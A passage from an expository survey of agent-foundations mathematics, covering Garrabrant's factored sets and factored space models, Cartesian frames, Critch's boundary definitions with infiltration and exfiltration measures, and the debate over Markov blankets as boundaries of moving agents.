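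The closing section of the 2021 paper, on applications and future work, describes a closer mathematical connection. A factored set model of W is a factored set S with a function from S to W. If S has two factors, A and E, the function goes from A × E to W, which makes it a Cartesian frame. Garrabrant says the only difference is that the model doesn't record which factor is the agent. Another small difference is that a factor needs at least two possible answers, so a frame whose environment has a single option, such as ⊥, corresponds to a model with at most one factor. Team membership also carries over. The member becomes one factor, the rest of the team a second and the environment a third, and the first two together represent the team.

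On the four-step scale this is a translation, although Garrabrant only sketches it and uses it for nothing else in the paper.

Garrabrant had to change the general definition of a subagent, and in the interview he proposed that C is a subagent of D if C is orthogonal to W given D, where W is the part of the world that matters. For example, if a team deals with outsiders only through official announcements, someone who knows the announcements learns nothing more about the effect on the world from hearing what one member said in a private meeting. The new definition captures much of the old idea, but it is symmetric in C and W, unlike the original. Garrabrant thought the change might have lost something. The theorem that splits subagency into commitment and team membership was proved for the old definition and would have to be proved again for the new one.

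The paper also defines observation in terms of orthogonality. An agent observes an event if its choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens and, when the event doesn't happen, is orthogonal to everything the agent cares about. Suppose a predictor fills a transparent box according to its forecast of what the agent will do. The agent can see the contents but doesn't observe them in this sense, because they depend on the agent's choice.

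Garrabrant believed factored sets kept many of the benefits of frames and added a meaningful notion of time, which frames "mostly" failed to provide. He told Filan he hoped to carry over much of the rest.

Without Cartesian frames, the 2021 paper would lose only a short discussion in a section that Garrabrant himself calls speculative. The definitions of history, orthogonality and time would be unaffected, as would the fundamental theorem and both worked examples of inferring time. Their proofs use partitions, polynomials and elementary set theory, but no theorems about frames. Garrabrant knew the earlier theory better than anyone, yet he found it more useful as a source of problems than as a source of results. The 2024 paper doesn't cite Cartesian frames at all.

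### The 2024 restatement

In *Factored Space Models*, Garrabrant and colleagues replace partitions with random variables, which are more familiar to statisticians. The set S becomes a sample space that is a product of factors, each with its own independent background variable. Anything a researcher can observe is a function of these background variables. Orthogonality becomes "structural independence" and the order in time becomes "structural time". The mathematics hardly changes, because every random variable partitions the sample space into parts, one for each of its values.

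The paper's motivating example shows what causal graphs can't do. Suppose a weather station averages a list of thirty daily temperatures (X) and sends the average (Y) over a noisy line, where it arrives as a signal (Z). Once the average is known, the list gives no further information about the signal. The list also determines the average, so the signal adds no information about the average once the list is known. The signal and the temperatures are still clearly related.

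Researchers use a rule called d-separation to find which independences a causal graph implies. The rule checks whether the known variables block every relevant path between the others. It has a property called intersection, which means that if Z is separated from X given Y, and from Y given X, then Z is separated from X and Y together. A graph that showed both independences in the weather example would therefore also imply that the signal was independent of the temperatures. Since the signal does depend on them, every graph of these three variables either omits a real independence or asserts a false one.

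A factored space model of the same situation has a factor for each day's temperature and one for the noise. Given the average, the history of the list contains only temperature factors, and the history of the signal contains only the noise factor. Given the list, the average has an empty history because the list determines it. So both independences hold. With nothing given, the histories of the list and the signal overlap, as expected.

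Structural independence also differs from ordinary independence. A variable that is structurally independent of two others is also structurally independent of the pair, because if it shares no factor with either, it shares none with both together. Ordinary independence doesn't guarantee this. Suppose someone encrypts a message by taking its XOR with a random string of fair bits. The message is independent of the random string and also of the encrypted text, but not of the two together, since together they reveal it. The message and the encrypted text are structurally dependent, though, because the sender computed the encrypted text from the message.

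The paper's construction turns any causal graph into a factored space model by giving each variable a separate factor for every combination of values its direct causes can take. In the pavement example, suppose the season is either dry or wet and each of the other variables also has two values. Rain then has two factors, one for whether it would rain in the dry season and one for the wet season, and the actual season determines which one applies. The sprinkler also has two factors, the wet pavement four, the slippery pavement two and the season one, for a total of eleven. The sample space therefore has 2,048 elements, although only 32 combinations of the five variables are observable.

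This construction preserves what the graph shows. The history of rain includes the season, so the season comes before rain. Once the season is known to be dry, the history of rain shrinks to its dry-season factor and the history of the sprinkler to a different factor, so rain and the sprinkler are structurally independent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the construction also preserves the graph's order, with one variable strictly before another exactly when it is an ancestor in the graph. The reverse construction isn't always possible, since some factored space models, like the one for the weather station, have no matching graph.

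*Factored Space Models* restates the fundamental theorem for random variables and gives a new proof. The difficult half, called completeness, is that two variables are structurally independent if they are conditionally independent in every distribution that respects the factors. The new proof shows that an event's history contains exactly the factors that can affect its probability. If the histories of two events share a factor, that factor can affect the probability of both, and the proof shows that the events then can't be independent in every such distribution.

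The paper also proves a stronger version, in which the independence needs to hold only throughout some small region of the permitted distributions. The fair coins don't meet this condition, because even the slightest change to the second coin's odds from exactly fair makes XOR and the first coin dependent. With finite data, a researcher may still be unable to tell coincidental independence from structural independence.

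People other than the theory's inventor, Garrabrant, did much of the work on this second step. According to the statement of contributions, Garrabrant conceived and developed the framework and first proved the theorem. Matthias Mayer recast the theory in its new form and found the new proof, described in the statement as "more elegant". Magdalena Wache clarified the relationship to Bayes nets, developed examples and wrote most of the paper. Leon Lang worked on the exposition of the proof, and Holger Dell gave guidance and edited the text.

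By the removal test, *Factored Space Models* depends completely on the 2021 theory. Without the concepts of history, orthogonality and time, and the statement of the fundamental theorem, the paper would have nothing to restate or prove. It supplies its own proof of the theorem, so it doesn't depend on the 2021 proof. The paper is strong evidence that others could learn and improve the theory, but weaker evidence that they could have done so without the theory's inventor, who is its first author.

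### Machine-checked proofs and infinite sets

Ramana Kumar, who questioned Garrabrant about the definitions during the 2021 talk, has written formalisations of Garrabrant's work, which restate its definitions and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to verify every step. They depend entirely on the original theory and mainly add confidence that its proofs are correct.

Extending the theory to infinite sets is harder. Garrabrant hoped that the extension would allow a treatment of continuous time and perhaps be useful in physics. The first difficulty is that a history may not exist. An example is the set of all infinite sequences of zeros and ones, with one factor for each position, and the question of whether a sequence contains only finitely many ones. The answer doesn't depend on the first ten positions, or the first million, so any infinite tail of the sequence is enough to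 determine it. No position belongs to every tail, so there is no smallest set of factors that settles the question.

The fundamental theorem also fails. The questions "Is every digit zero?" and "Is every digit one?" both depend on all the positions, so they shouldn't count as orthogonal. But if the digits are independent, at least one of the two sequences, all zeros or all ones, must have probability zero. An event with probability zero is independent of everything, so the two questions are independent in every permitted distribution.

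Garrabrant discusses three ways of defining orthogonality for infinite sets. One defines the history as the factors common to all sufficient sets, even when those factors don't settle the question. The question about finitely many ones would then have an empty history and be orthogonal to itself, as though its answer were fixed in advance. This agrees with Kolmogorov's zero-one law, which implies that the answer has probability zero or one whenever the digits are independent. Garrabrant still preferred another approach, which merges factors until only finitely many remain and then tests for orthogonality as before.

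He also conjectured that the fundamental theorem holds when there are finitely many factors but each may have infinitely many possible answers. Histories are well defined in that case, but his proof doesn't carry over directly. The new proof in *Factored Space Models* doesn't settle the conjecture, because Garrabrant and colleagues also assume a finite sample space.

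## Agent boundaries and Cartesian frames

Neither Garrabrant nor Critch proved anything about how Cartesian frames relate to agent boundaries, though a theorem connecting them seems achievable because both begin by dividing the world into an agent and its surroundings. The two researchers agreed about most things and compared their ideas at length. Garrabrant restated boundaries in terms of frames and factored sets when he replied to Critch's draft.

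### A world in four parts

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a living system by four properties. It is part of the world. Its boundary approximately separates its interior, which he calls the viscera, from everything outside. Some features of the boundary carry influence outward, and others carry it inward. The boundary and the interior together make decisions that maintain all four properties, including this one. Critch made the last property circular on purpose, because systems that act to preserve themselves tend to last longer and are therefore more common.

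Critch treats the world as a Markov chain, in which each state is a complete description of the world at one time step and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. He then rewrites each state as four variables: the environment (E), the interior (V), the passive boundary (P) and the active boundary (A). P consists of the boundary features that the environment mainly controls, which can be thought of as perceptions, and A consists of those that the interior mainly controls, which can be thought of as actions. In a bacterium, for example, P might include the surface receptors, A the flagella, and V the internal chemistry.

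The rewriting must be a bijection, so every state of the world corresponds to exactly one combination of V, A, P and E. The four variables needn't correspond to separate regions of space.

If the boundary is perfect, then from one time step to the next, the environment does not directly affect the interior or the active boundary (A), and the interior does not directly affect the environment or the passive boundary (P). Influence can still travel inward through P or outward through A, but this takes more than one step.

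### Infiltration and exfiltration

Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information. Suppose someone already knows the present interior and both halves of the boundary. Infiltration is the number of bits by which learning the present environment would improve their prediction of the next interior and active boundary:

Infil = Aggₜ I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

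Exfiltration is the same quantity with inside and outside exchanged:

Exfil = Aggₜ I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Agg stands for any way of combining the values for different times into one number. Critch suggests an average, a discounted average or the maximum.

To illustrate the first formula, let each of the four variables be a single bit. At every step, E is a fresh toss of a fair coin, independent of the present V, A and P, and the next A never depends on E. Given V, A and P, the uncertainty about E is then exactly 1 bit, and infiltration is the amount by which also knowing the next V reduces that uncertainty.

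| How the interior changes | Infiltration |
|---|---|
| V copies P | 0 bits |
| V copies E | 1 bit |
| V copies E, with a 10% chance of error | about 0.53 bits |

The third figure is the same as for the friend who misreports a coin toss one time in ten.

Information about the coin can still reach the interior through ordinary perception, without any infiltration. If P copies E at one step and V copies P at the next, the result of the toss reaches V two steps later. By then it is part of the known state of the boundary, so the formula gives zero.

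Conditioning on P also reveals leaks that would otherwise be missed. Suppose P is a fair coin too, and the next V is the XOR of P and E. The new V on its own is independent of E, but anyone who knows P can work out E from the new V, so infiltration is 1 bit.

Measured infiltration depends on how the world behaves, because mutual information measures only the reduction in uncertainty. If the coin in the environment has two heads, infiltration is zero even when V copies it every time. Infiltration also depends on how it is aggregated over time. If V copies a fair coin on every tenth step and ignores it otherwise, average infiltration is 0.1 bits and maximum infiltration is 1 bit.

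Leaks can also run in only one direction. An observer who scanned a person's brain without disturbing it would cause exfiltration but no infiltration. When infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, Critch calls the boundary a perfect information boundary.

### Decisions as predictions

The fourth property, decision-making, is defined using a decision rule, which takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule doesn't take E as an input, although the true probabilities may depend on E. Critch allows almost any kind of rule, including one that comes from a neural network or one that describes an agent settling for a good enough option instead of seeking the best.

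He then needs a measure of how badly a rule describes the system. One of his two suggestions is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits of surprise from forecasting with the rule instead of the true probabilities. In the example where V copies the coin, a rule that ignores the coin can do no better than forecast 50–50, and its error is 1 bit. When V copies the coin with a 10% chance of error, the best such rule has an error of 0.53 bits. Both errors match the earlier numbers because, with this measure, the smallest error that any rule can achieve at a single step always equals the infiltration at that step.

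Critch shows that a decision rule can describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. If the rule matches the true probabilities, E makes no difference to the next V and A once V, A and P are known, which is what zero infiltration means. The result holds for any error measure that is zero exactly when the rule matches the true probabilities. He also defines a situation rule, which predicts the next P and E from the present A, P and E and works perfectly only if exfiltration is zero.

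Critch warns that a low error shows only that the rule predicts the system well, not that the system decides well. A moth that always flies towards light may follow a simple rule perfectly until it reaches a candle, but the rule fits badly over an interval that extends beyond that moment. For Critch, a system survives as a decision-maker if its decisions don't make the rule that describes them inaccurate.

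The decision rule also lets Critch distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. In his example, two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, open up to exchange DNA. If Alex opens in a way that lets Bailey's own decision rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open too, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Critch suspects that colonies of quite arbitrary living systems would tend to develop norms of respecting boundaries, because the definition uses only concepts, such as information and causation, that very different systems could share. He labels this speculation but adds, "I think there's a theorem here."

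### What Critch says about frames

Near the end of the post, Critch writes that his formalism is a lot like a Cartesian frame extended in time, except that he divides what Garrabrant calls the agent into a boundary and an interior.

One can make the resemblance more exact than Critch does. If the starting state is fixed, nothing leaks, and chance affects the inside and the outside independently, then any decision rule and any situation rule together determine the probability of every future history. A table with decision rules as rows, situation rules as columns and the resulting probability distributions as entries is a Cartesian frame. The table leaves out much of what interested Critch, however, because it doesn't show which features belong to the boundary or how much a less perfect boundary would leak.

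The theories also treat choice differently. The most basic assumption of Cartesian frames is that an agent, as Garrabrant and colleagues put it, "can freely choose from a set of available actions." A frame therefore lists what could happen but does not include probabilities. Critch starts with the probabilities of what does happen and describes a system as making decisions if a rule of the right form predicts its behavior.

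### Objects and states

In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant imagines a world of basic objects, such as atoms or the cells in the Game of Life, each of which can be in several states. One can pick out an agent by listing the objects inside it, which partitions the objects into two sets, a (inside) and e (outside). One can also describe the agent by the states it can be in. If A is the set of all ways of assigning states to the objects in a, and E is the corresponding set for e, then the set of all possible worlds is A × E. Each partition of the objects thus gives a factorisation of the set of possible worlds. For the purposes of the post, Garrabrant calls the partition a boundary and the factorisation a frame.

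Every boundary gives a frame in this way, but many frames don't come from any boundary. In a world of two cells, each alive or dead, the only way to draw a boundary is to put one cell inside and the other outside. But the four possible states also factorise into the questions "Is the first cell alive?" and "Do the two cells match?", because the two answers together determine the state of both cells. A frame could assign the first question to the agent and the second to the environment, and no division of the cells would produce that frame.

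Garrabrant prefers frames mainly because he doubts that the world comes divided into the right objects. Atoms may be enough to describe a physical organism, but it is much less clear which objects make up a gene, a meme or an algorithm. Even a physical organism is a difficult case if something in its environment is predicting it. Garrabrant expects such "informational organisms" to grow more powerful relative to physical ones, so he wants a theory that covers them. He also argues that starting from a list of objects assumes half the problem is already solved, although he concedes in a note that this argument is weaker than it sounds.

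Garrabrant also gives up here on finding a single true factorisation, which had largely been the purpose of finite factored sets. He now expects to need several frames at once, with no common factorisation underlying them. In the two-cell world, for example, one factorisation has a factor for the state of each cell, while another has one factor for the state of the first cell and one for whether the two cells match. Each factor has only two possible values, so none can be split into smaller factors, and no finer factorisation refines both.

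### Thick boundaries

So far, Garrabrant's boundary only divides the world into an inside and an outside, which he calls a thin boundary. Critch's boundaries are thick, since they have states of their own. Garrabrant models a thick boundary as the overlap between the inside and the outside.

Three cells in a row are enough to illustrate this. Let the inside be the first two cells and the outside the last two, so that the middle cell is the boundary. The inside has four possible states and so does the outside. If they could vary independently there would be sixteen combinations, but the two must agree about the middle cell, and only eight combinations do. For each of the two states of the middle cell, the first and third cells can still take any of their four joint states. Garrabrant's general formula for the set of possible worlds has the same form:

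S = Σ_f (A|f) × (E|f)

Here f runs over the possible states of the boundary, A|f is the set of inside states compatible with f, and E|f is the set of outside states compatible with f. This is roughly conditional orthogonality, the relation from finite factored sets in which two things depend on no common factor once a third is known. Garrabrant acknowledges that he uses it loosely. In his restatement, a thick frame is a factoring of the world into an inside and an outside that are orthogonal given the boundary.

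Garrabrant's version differs from Critch's in two small ways. First, Critch keeps the interior, boundary and environment separate, while Garrabrant counts the boundary as part of both the inside and the outside. Second, the number of possible interiors in Garrabrant's formula may depend on the state of the boundary, while in Critch's product every interior is at least formally possible with every boundary. A cell with a burst membrane, for instance, may have far fewer possible interiors than an intact one. It is easy to convert Critch's form to Garrabrant's by adding the boundary to each side, but the reverse conversion can fail because of the second difference.

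Garrabrant concludes from the restatement that, physical objects aside, keeping a boundary intact means keeping the inside and outside independent. On this view, keeping information in preserves privacy, and keeping outside features from controlling the inside preserves free will. Critch's exfiltration and infiltration roughly measure failures of privacy and free will, respectively, but Garrabrant's formula has no counterpart to either measure.

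### The argument over direction and time

Garrabrant had written his post a month earlier, in response to a draft in which the split between active and passive boundaries was not yet central, and he published it without changes. In a comment he warned that some of it might be out of date. In particular, he thought he had given too little weight to a fault in factored sets, which can't represent "the direction of entanglement". Orthogonality is symmetric, so if the inside is orthogonal to the outside given the boundary, the outside is also orthogonal to the inside. A thick frame can't show whether a feature of the boundary carries influence inward or outward. In Critch's formulas the direction comes from the time steps, since infiltration compares the environment now with the system a moment later.

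Garrabrant repeated the point in his comments under *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, where he called the post his favourite reading on LessWrong in the past year. He had been thinking of separation as symmetric despite knowing this was a mistake, and Critch's arrows had made him see how important the mistake was. He wanted to repair factored sets so that boundaries could be features of the world instead of sets of nodes in a diagram.

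He also doubted that a boundary divides neatly into an active and a passive part. He would have defined the active part as the smallest part containing all information flowing out of the interior, and the passive part as the smallest containing all information flowing in from the environment, but the two might overlap. Critch replied that one could assign each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant accepted that this would produce a clean split but thought it might be artificial, since both sides may control some features and neither may control others.

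They also disagreed about time. In Critch's model, time moves forward in steps that are the same everywhere. Garrabrant has avoided models of this kind since his work on logical induction in 2016, and in *Boundaries vs Frames* he writes that he thinks of orthogonality and time as basically the same concept. On this view, the history of an agent's development might count as part of its boundary, because it helps separate the agent from its surroundings. He admits that this isn't very workable as advice, and that a simple notion of time is better than saying nothing.

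Critch and Garrabrant settled the terminology more easily. Critch objected to reserving "boundary" for partitions of objects because he also wanted to use it for social boundaries, which are hard to describe as divisions between particles. He pointed out that the post used four words, "partition", "boundary", "factorization" and "frame", for two ideas. He proposed "part" for a piece of the set of objects and "factor" for a piece of the set of states, which would allow the terms "boundary part" and "boundary factor". Garrabrant agreed completely. Critch then suggested renaming Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations". Garrabrant declined because he saw little benefit and cared more about developing factored sets than about the older theory.

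### What each side would lose

By the removal test, *«Boundaries», Part 3a* uses Cartesian frames as a comparison. Deleting them would remove one paragraph and a line in the summary. The definitions use Markov chains, causal diagrams and mutual information, and the result about zero infiltration follows from those definitions alone. Critch tells readers at the start that the comparisons with related work are not prerequisites.

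The theory of Cartesian frames can't depend on Critch's definition, which came later, but *Boundaries vs Frames* does draw on his work. That work prompted it, and without it the discussion of thick boundaries would probably be missing, since Garrabrant introduces them as what Critch largely wants to talk about. The step from partitions to factorisations and the formula for thick frames don't depend on Critch, because Garrabrant builds both from his own concepts. The step to factorisations translates a simple division of objects into Garrabrant's terms, but it doesn't cover Critch's full definition, which includes time steps, two directions and leaks measured in bits.

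One commenter on Garrabrant's post asked whether anything prevented Critch's definition from being fully compatible with factored sets, and nobody in the thread answered. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets gives part of the answer for perfect boundaries. It applies if there are finitely many time steps and V, A, P and E at each step are partitions of a factored set of histories. Infiltration at a step is then zero in every distribution that respects the factors if and only if the next V and A are orthogonal to the present E given the present V, A and P.

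However, Critch's measure uses only one distribution, so it can be zero by accident, as with the two-headed coin. Orthogonality either holds or fails, so it can't measure the size of a leak, such as 0.53 bits. The argument also uses Critch's time steps, so Garrabrant's main objection remains unanswered.

Nobody appears to have published a proof of the correspondence, even in this limited form. In a February 2024 dialogue, davidad credited the mathematics of boundaries to Critch but called its single clock for the whole world "clearly inadequate". He preferred a partial order, in which some pairs of events have no order. He thought Garrabrant's account of time was better still, and that defining boundaries within it would be even harder but worth spending time on.

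Two months later, mathematicians at a workshop on boundaries had still not agreed on more basic terms. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) describes a group working slowly through a talk by Nathaniel Virgo on control theory. When Virgo wrote a map from E × A to itself, he meant an ordinary function on sets, but other participants were reading it, without saying so, in terms of different branches of category theory. The discussion kept turning into an argument about words such as "system" and "dynamics" before it could reach "boundary". The proposed remedy was to adopt definitions from David Jaz Myers's theory of systems, with polynomial functors as one alternative, and the suggestions included neither Cartesian frames nor factored sets.

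Later writers have taken up Critch's definition more often than Garrabrant's reply. The automatic list of pages linking to *«Boundaries», Part 3a* has 23 entries, the latest from June 2026, while the list for *Boundaries vs Frames* has ten, none later than January 2024. Some of the links to Critch reflect real use. For example, *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms* depends on Critch's two measures, infiltration and exfiltration, to analyze angle shooting, which means gaining an unfair advantage without quite breaking the rules.

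Other papers have weaker links to Critch's work. Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) presents a program that searches for agents in unlabelled data by grouping related variables, then testing whether each group has a boundary that leaks less than a chosen amount of mutual information. In simulations, the program merged agents that shared resources and counted identical solar panels responding to the same sunlight as one agent. Zarncke divides the variables into four kinds, much as Critch does, but takes the division from a 2018 paper by Michael Kirchhoff, Karl Friston and others. The paper lists Critch's series as related reading, but the program does not depend on it. *An Informal Definition of Goals for Embedded Agents* (2026) cites Critch only in a footnote, as one of two sources for a mathematical treatment of partitions.

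## The dispute over Markov blankets as agent boundaries

In November 2023, Demski published an argument by Eisenstat that no Markov blanket can be the boundary of an agent that moves. Its main target was Critch's definition. Wentworth, from the natural abstractions program, answered in the comments, and Demski withdrew the general form of the argument.

### What Critch took from Wentworth and what he added

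In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch credits Wentworth with stressing the importance of Markov blankets but takes no definition or theorem from him. Critch adds a split of the blanket into active and passive parts, which he thinks decision theory needs.

Others had already made a similar split. After finishing his second draft, Critch found nearly the same diagram in a 2022 textbook on active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of living systems. A commenter then pointed him to an earlier version in a 2013 paper. Critch still disagreed with Friston's school. The textbook describes organisms as minimising free energy, roughly their surprise at what they perceive. Critch thinks many organisms settle for good enough, and that they last because they keep functioning as decision-makers.

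### A glider that might turn

Eisenstat argues that a Markov blanket in a Bayes net is a set of nodes chosen before the value of any variable is known, but an agent in the physical world doesn't stay at the same nodes.

A glider in the Game of Life illustrates the problem. It is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If the Bayes net has a separate node for each cell at each step, and the glider is alone on the grid with a known starting position, one can list every node it will occupy and draw a Markov blanket around them.

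If a coin toss decides whether the starting grid also contains a reflector, an arrangement of cells that turns gliders through a right angle, the glider has two possible paths beyond the reflector's location. A set of nodes that covers both paths always includes a stretch of empty grid, and a set that covers neither does not contain the glider after that point. A set that covers one path contains the glider in half of the possible histories and only empty grid in the rest. If a second coin toss decided whether the glider existed at all, the same problem would begin at the first step.

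Observing the glider's path doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the model before any values are known. Once all the values are known, every variable is trivially independent of every other. Demski concluded that blankets suit only agents on predictable paths, but almost everything people call an agent changes course in response to its surroundings. Giving the model a node for the agent at each moment, wherever it is, requires having already located the agent, so the blanket is no longer needed to find it.

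The grid has blankets, even around a single cell at a single moment. In a one-dimensional automaton where each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, that blanket contains ten nodes: three from the step before, three from the step after, and two on each side at the same step. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) discuss a grid of this kind and conclude that having a blanket isn't enough to make something an object.

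### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth thought Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A set of nodes that cuts a Bayes net in two is one kind of blanket, which Wentworth called structural. More generally, a blanket can be any random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another, including a variable computed from many nodes. One such variable is "the states of the cells around the glider, wherever it is". It has a definite value in every history that contains the glider, though different cells supply that value in different histories. Where there is no glider, its value can be "none".

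An example shows how much this matters for infiltration, Critch's measure of inward leakage. A creature occupies one of two cells, left or right, and carries a bit that never changes. The other cell contains air, modeled as a new random bit at each step. A random stimulus determines the creature's next cell. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the creature has no separate boundary, and everything outside the interior counts as environment.

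| What counts as the interior | Infiltration per step |
|---|---|
| The contents of the left cell | about 0.45 bits |
| The creature's bit, wherever the creature is | 0 bits |
| The creature's bit and its position | 1 bit |

The left cell leaks because its next contents depend on where the creature is and where the stimulus sends the creature. The creature's bit keeps its value. The creature's position leaks one full bit of information because the stimulus sets it directly. This leak disappears if the creature first registers the stimulus on a passive boundary and moves one step later.

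Critch's definition permits the middle row. It requires a one-to-one rewriting of the state of the world, and the creature's bit, the air's bit and the creature's position together determine what both cells contain. A commenter under Demski's post made a similar point. Eisenstat's argument therefore counts against treating the interior as a fixed region, which Critch's definition doesn't require.

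Wentworth didn't think he had settled the matter. He had expected Demski to object, and when Demski agreed, he wrote out the objection himself. He argued that someone still has to choose the variables, and a person who knows which function of the cells is the glider's surface would seem to already know where the glider is. Wentworth considered this basically correct, and took it to mean that the simplest version of the theory lacks some account of where the agent is.

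Demski now defended blankets against Wentworth's objection. He argued that one can know that the temperature of someone's skin and the light falling on it form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Similarly, the value of the creature's bit doesn't reveal which cell the creature is in. But Wentworth's objection still applies to anyone who starts with unlabelled cells and has to discover that there is a creature. In a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Lakin's summary of Critch's definition, Wentworth said that he had no full answer for things that move, but that blankets "still seem like the right building block".

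### What the correction changed

Demski added a note at the top of his post saying that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. He also qualified the title, first with "no longer endorsed" and later with "Unless they're non-causal; see comments." The later wording is more accurate, because the argument still works against blankets defined on a causal graph of places and times.

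Lakin's summary had included an early form of the argument, written as an imaginary conversation that Demski had commented on in draft. The moving agent in it was a grasshopper that might hop either way. Lakin removed the passage when Demski changed his mind, but preserved it in a comment, *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*. In the conversation, Demski says that he knows of no existing framework that would do better, and specifically rules out Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, though he sees no fundamental reason why a suitable one couldn't exist. The passage thus criticizes Critch's program without presenting Garrabrant's as a better alternative.

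The change log under the summary records that Lakin deleted an introductory recap naming Cartesian frames as prior work on boundaries, explaining that it was no longer necessary. The explanation of Markov blankets that followed didn't rely on the recap, so removing the citation left it intact.

In this dispute, an argument and a correction to it passed between research programs. Demski's note depends on Wentworth's distinction between structural and other blankets, and Lakin's cut depends on Demski's note. But Wentworth appealed to the general definition of conditional independence, which belongs to no program, and used none of his own theorems about latent variables. No program had to change a definition or proof as a result.

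Demski reported that Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" with the reply but wondered what one gives up by no longer building the blanket from a causal graph. Demski guessed that one gives up causal properties, which Critch needs to speak of inputs and outputs.

Part of the loss concerns interventions. If a blanket consists of nodes, the graph shows what follows from changing one of them, but there is no such rule for changing a variable computed from many cells. For example, moving the glider ten cells east might mean overwriting the cells at its destination or shifting the glider's whole neighbourhood along with it, and the two can have different consequences.

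A computed variable is also less general than a structural blanket, because it may produce independence under only one probability distribution rather than under every distribution that fits the graph. Critch's time steps still supply a direction, but infiltration measures only how well someone could predict the interior, not how the interior would respond to interference.

One commenter proposed a remedy from research on causal abstraction, in which a coarse causal model is acceptable if interventions on it correspond to interventions on a more detailed model. Nobody in the discussion worked out how to apply this criterion to agents.

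### Which histories count

In 2024, a LessWrong writer known as Dalcy ran into the causal question while trying to apply Critch's definition. Dalcy planned to train a neural network to find the least leaky rewriting of a world, then compare two cellular automata, one full of random debris and one containing robust, glider-like patterns. Dalcy later withdrew the plan because infiltration depends on a probability distribution over world histories, and it wasn't clear which distribution to use.

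In a nearly empty world with a single drifting glider, many arbitrary ways of dividing the grid leak almost no information. Low leakage is more informative if the world also contains dangers, such as bullets that the pattern has to dodge, but then someone must decide which dangers to include and how often they occur. Histories in which everything turns into noise would not be useful either.

The two-headed coin, which reduced infiltration to zero, was an extreme case of this problem. A coin that lands tails once in a hundred tosses gives only about 0.08 bits of infiltration, although an interior that copies it is just as exposed as one that copies a fair coin.

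Dalcy answered that the distribution should come from the stable mechanisms of the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a scarce source of food. In that case it is better to start from a causal model and intervene on it directly. For example, a rock that exactly fits a pipe might seem to have the goal of blocking it, until someone changes the pipe's width and the rock fails to adapt.

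Dalcy recommended the method in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which uses causal models to identify agents. The method comes from research on causality at Google DeepMind, not from any of the five programs, although co-author Ramana Kumar also formalised Garrabrant's work. Dalcy also had reservations about this method, because causal structure is hard to discover among many noisy variables and the proof that the method is correct assumes that agents play their games perfectly.

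### Finding agents in data

Martin Biehl's thesis, *Formal Approaches to a Definition of Agents*, avoids fixed sets of nodes by defining an entity as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Suppose the glider goes straight in half of all histories, and two cells on the straight path are alive at certain steps in exactly those histories. Each cell is alive with probability 1/2. The probability that both are alive is also 1/2, compared with 1/4 if they were independent. Biehl's measure is the logarithm of the ratio of these two joint probabilities, which here is 1 bit. For larger patterns, it is the lowest value over all ways of dividing the pattern into parts. The glider that goes straight and the glider that turns are separate patterns, so they don't have to share a set of nodes.

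Beck and Ramstead keep the Markov blanket but let it move. They work within Friston's free energy principle, where critics had raised much the same objection using the example of a flame, which travels along a fuse while the material in it keeps changing. Their algorithm labels each small element of a system at each moment as environment, boundary or interior. An element can change its label, but it can't pass between interior and environment without first belonging to the boundary. The readings from each element depend only on a summary variable for its current label. The algorithm favours labellings that make the whole system's behaviour simplest to describe.

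Beck and Ramstead report that their algorithm produced correct labels in simple numerical experiments on a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, a simulated cell and the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. It infers from the data where the boundary is, the piece Wentworth thought was missing. Their derivation doesn't depend on his reply, however, so the two groups reached similar answers separately. The algorithm also doesn't remove Dalcy's difficulty, because Beck and Ramstead define a type of object by the statistics of its boundary, which they acknowledge makes the type specific to an environment.

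Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (December 2025) credits Wentworth and others with proposing to model an agent by a boundary that shields its inner states, and lists the movement of agents as a known problem with blankets. Zarncke suggests building the blanket from quantities that stay the same as the agent moves, which is similar to Wentworth's reply. But Zarncke's program doesn't do this, because it forms its clusters from a fixed list of variables.

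The test also differs from Critch's. Zarncke asks whether the next interior and the next environment are independent, given the present interior, sensors and actions, whereas Critch compares the next interior with the present environment. If the interior copies a coin that the environment tosses anew at each step, Critch's measure gives 1 bit of infiltration, yet the cluster passes Zarncke's test, because the next toss is independent of the one the interior copied. Zarncke's test can detect such a leak only if the environment retains some trace of what leaked.

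Zarncke reports lessons from simulations of simple state machines but gives no accuracy figures. Variables that seldom change are easy to misclassify, an overlooked common cause can hide the boundary between two agents, and the computation grows combinatorially with the number of variables. Zarncke says the method can't yet find agents in real-world data and mentions interventions as a promising extension. The post has 34 points and no comments on LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page, which was last edited in September 2026.

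Hallgren, whom Zarncke thanks as a reviewer, proposes a much faster search in *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut*. The method links every pair of variables with a weight equal to their mutual information, then looks for the division that cuts the least total weight. In a made-up cell with eight variables, the best cut separates the interior and membrane from the signals outside. Hallgren puts its weight at 1.8 bits, against 2.2 for a cut between the interior and the membrane. Both sums leave out a link of 0.2 bits, but correcting them doesn't change which cut is better.

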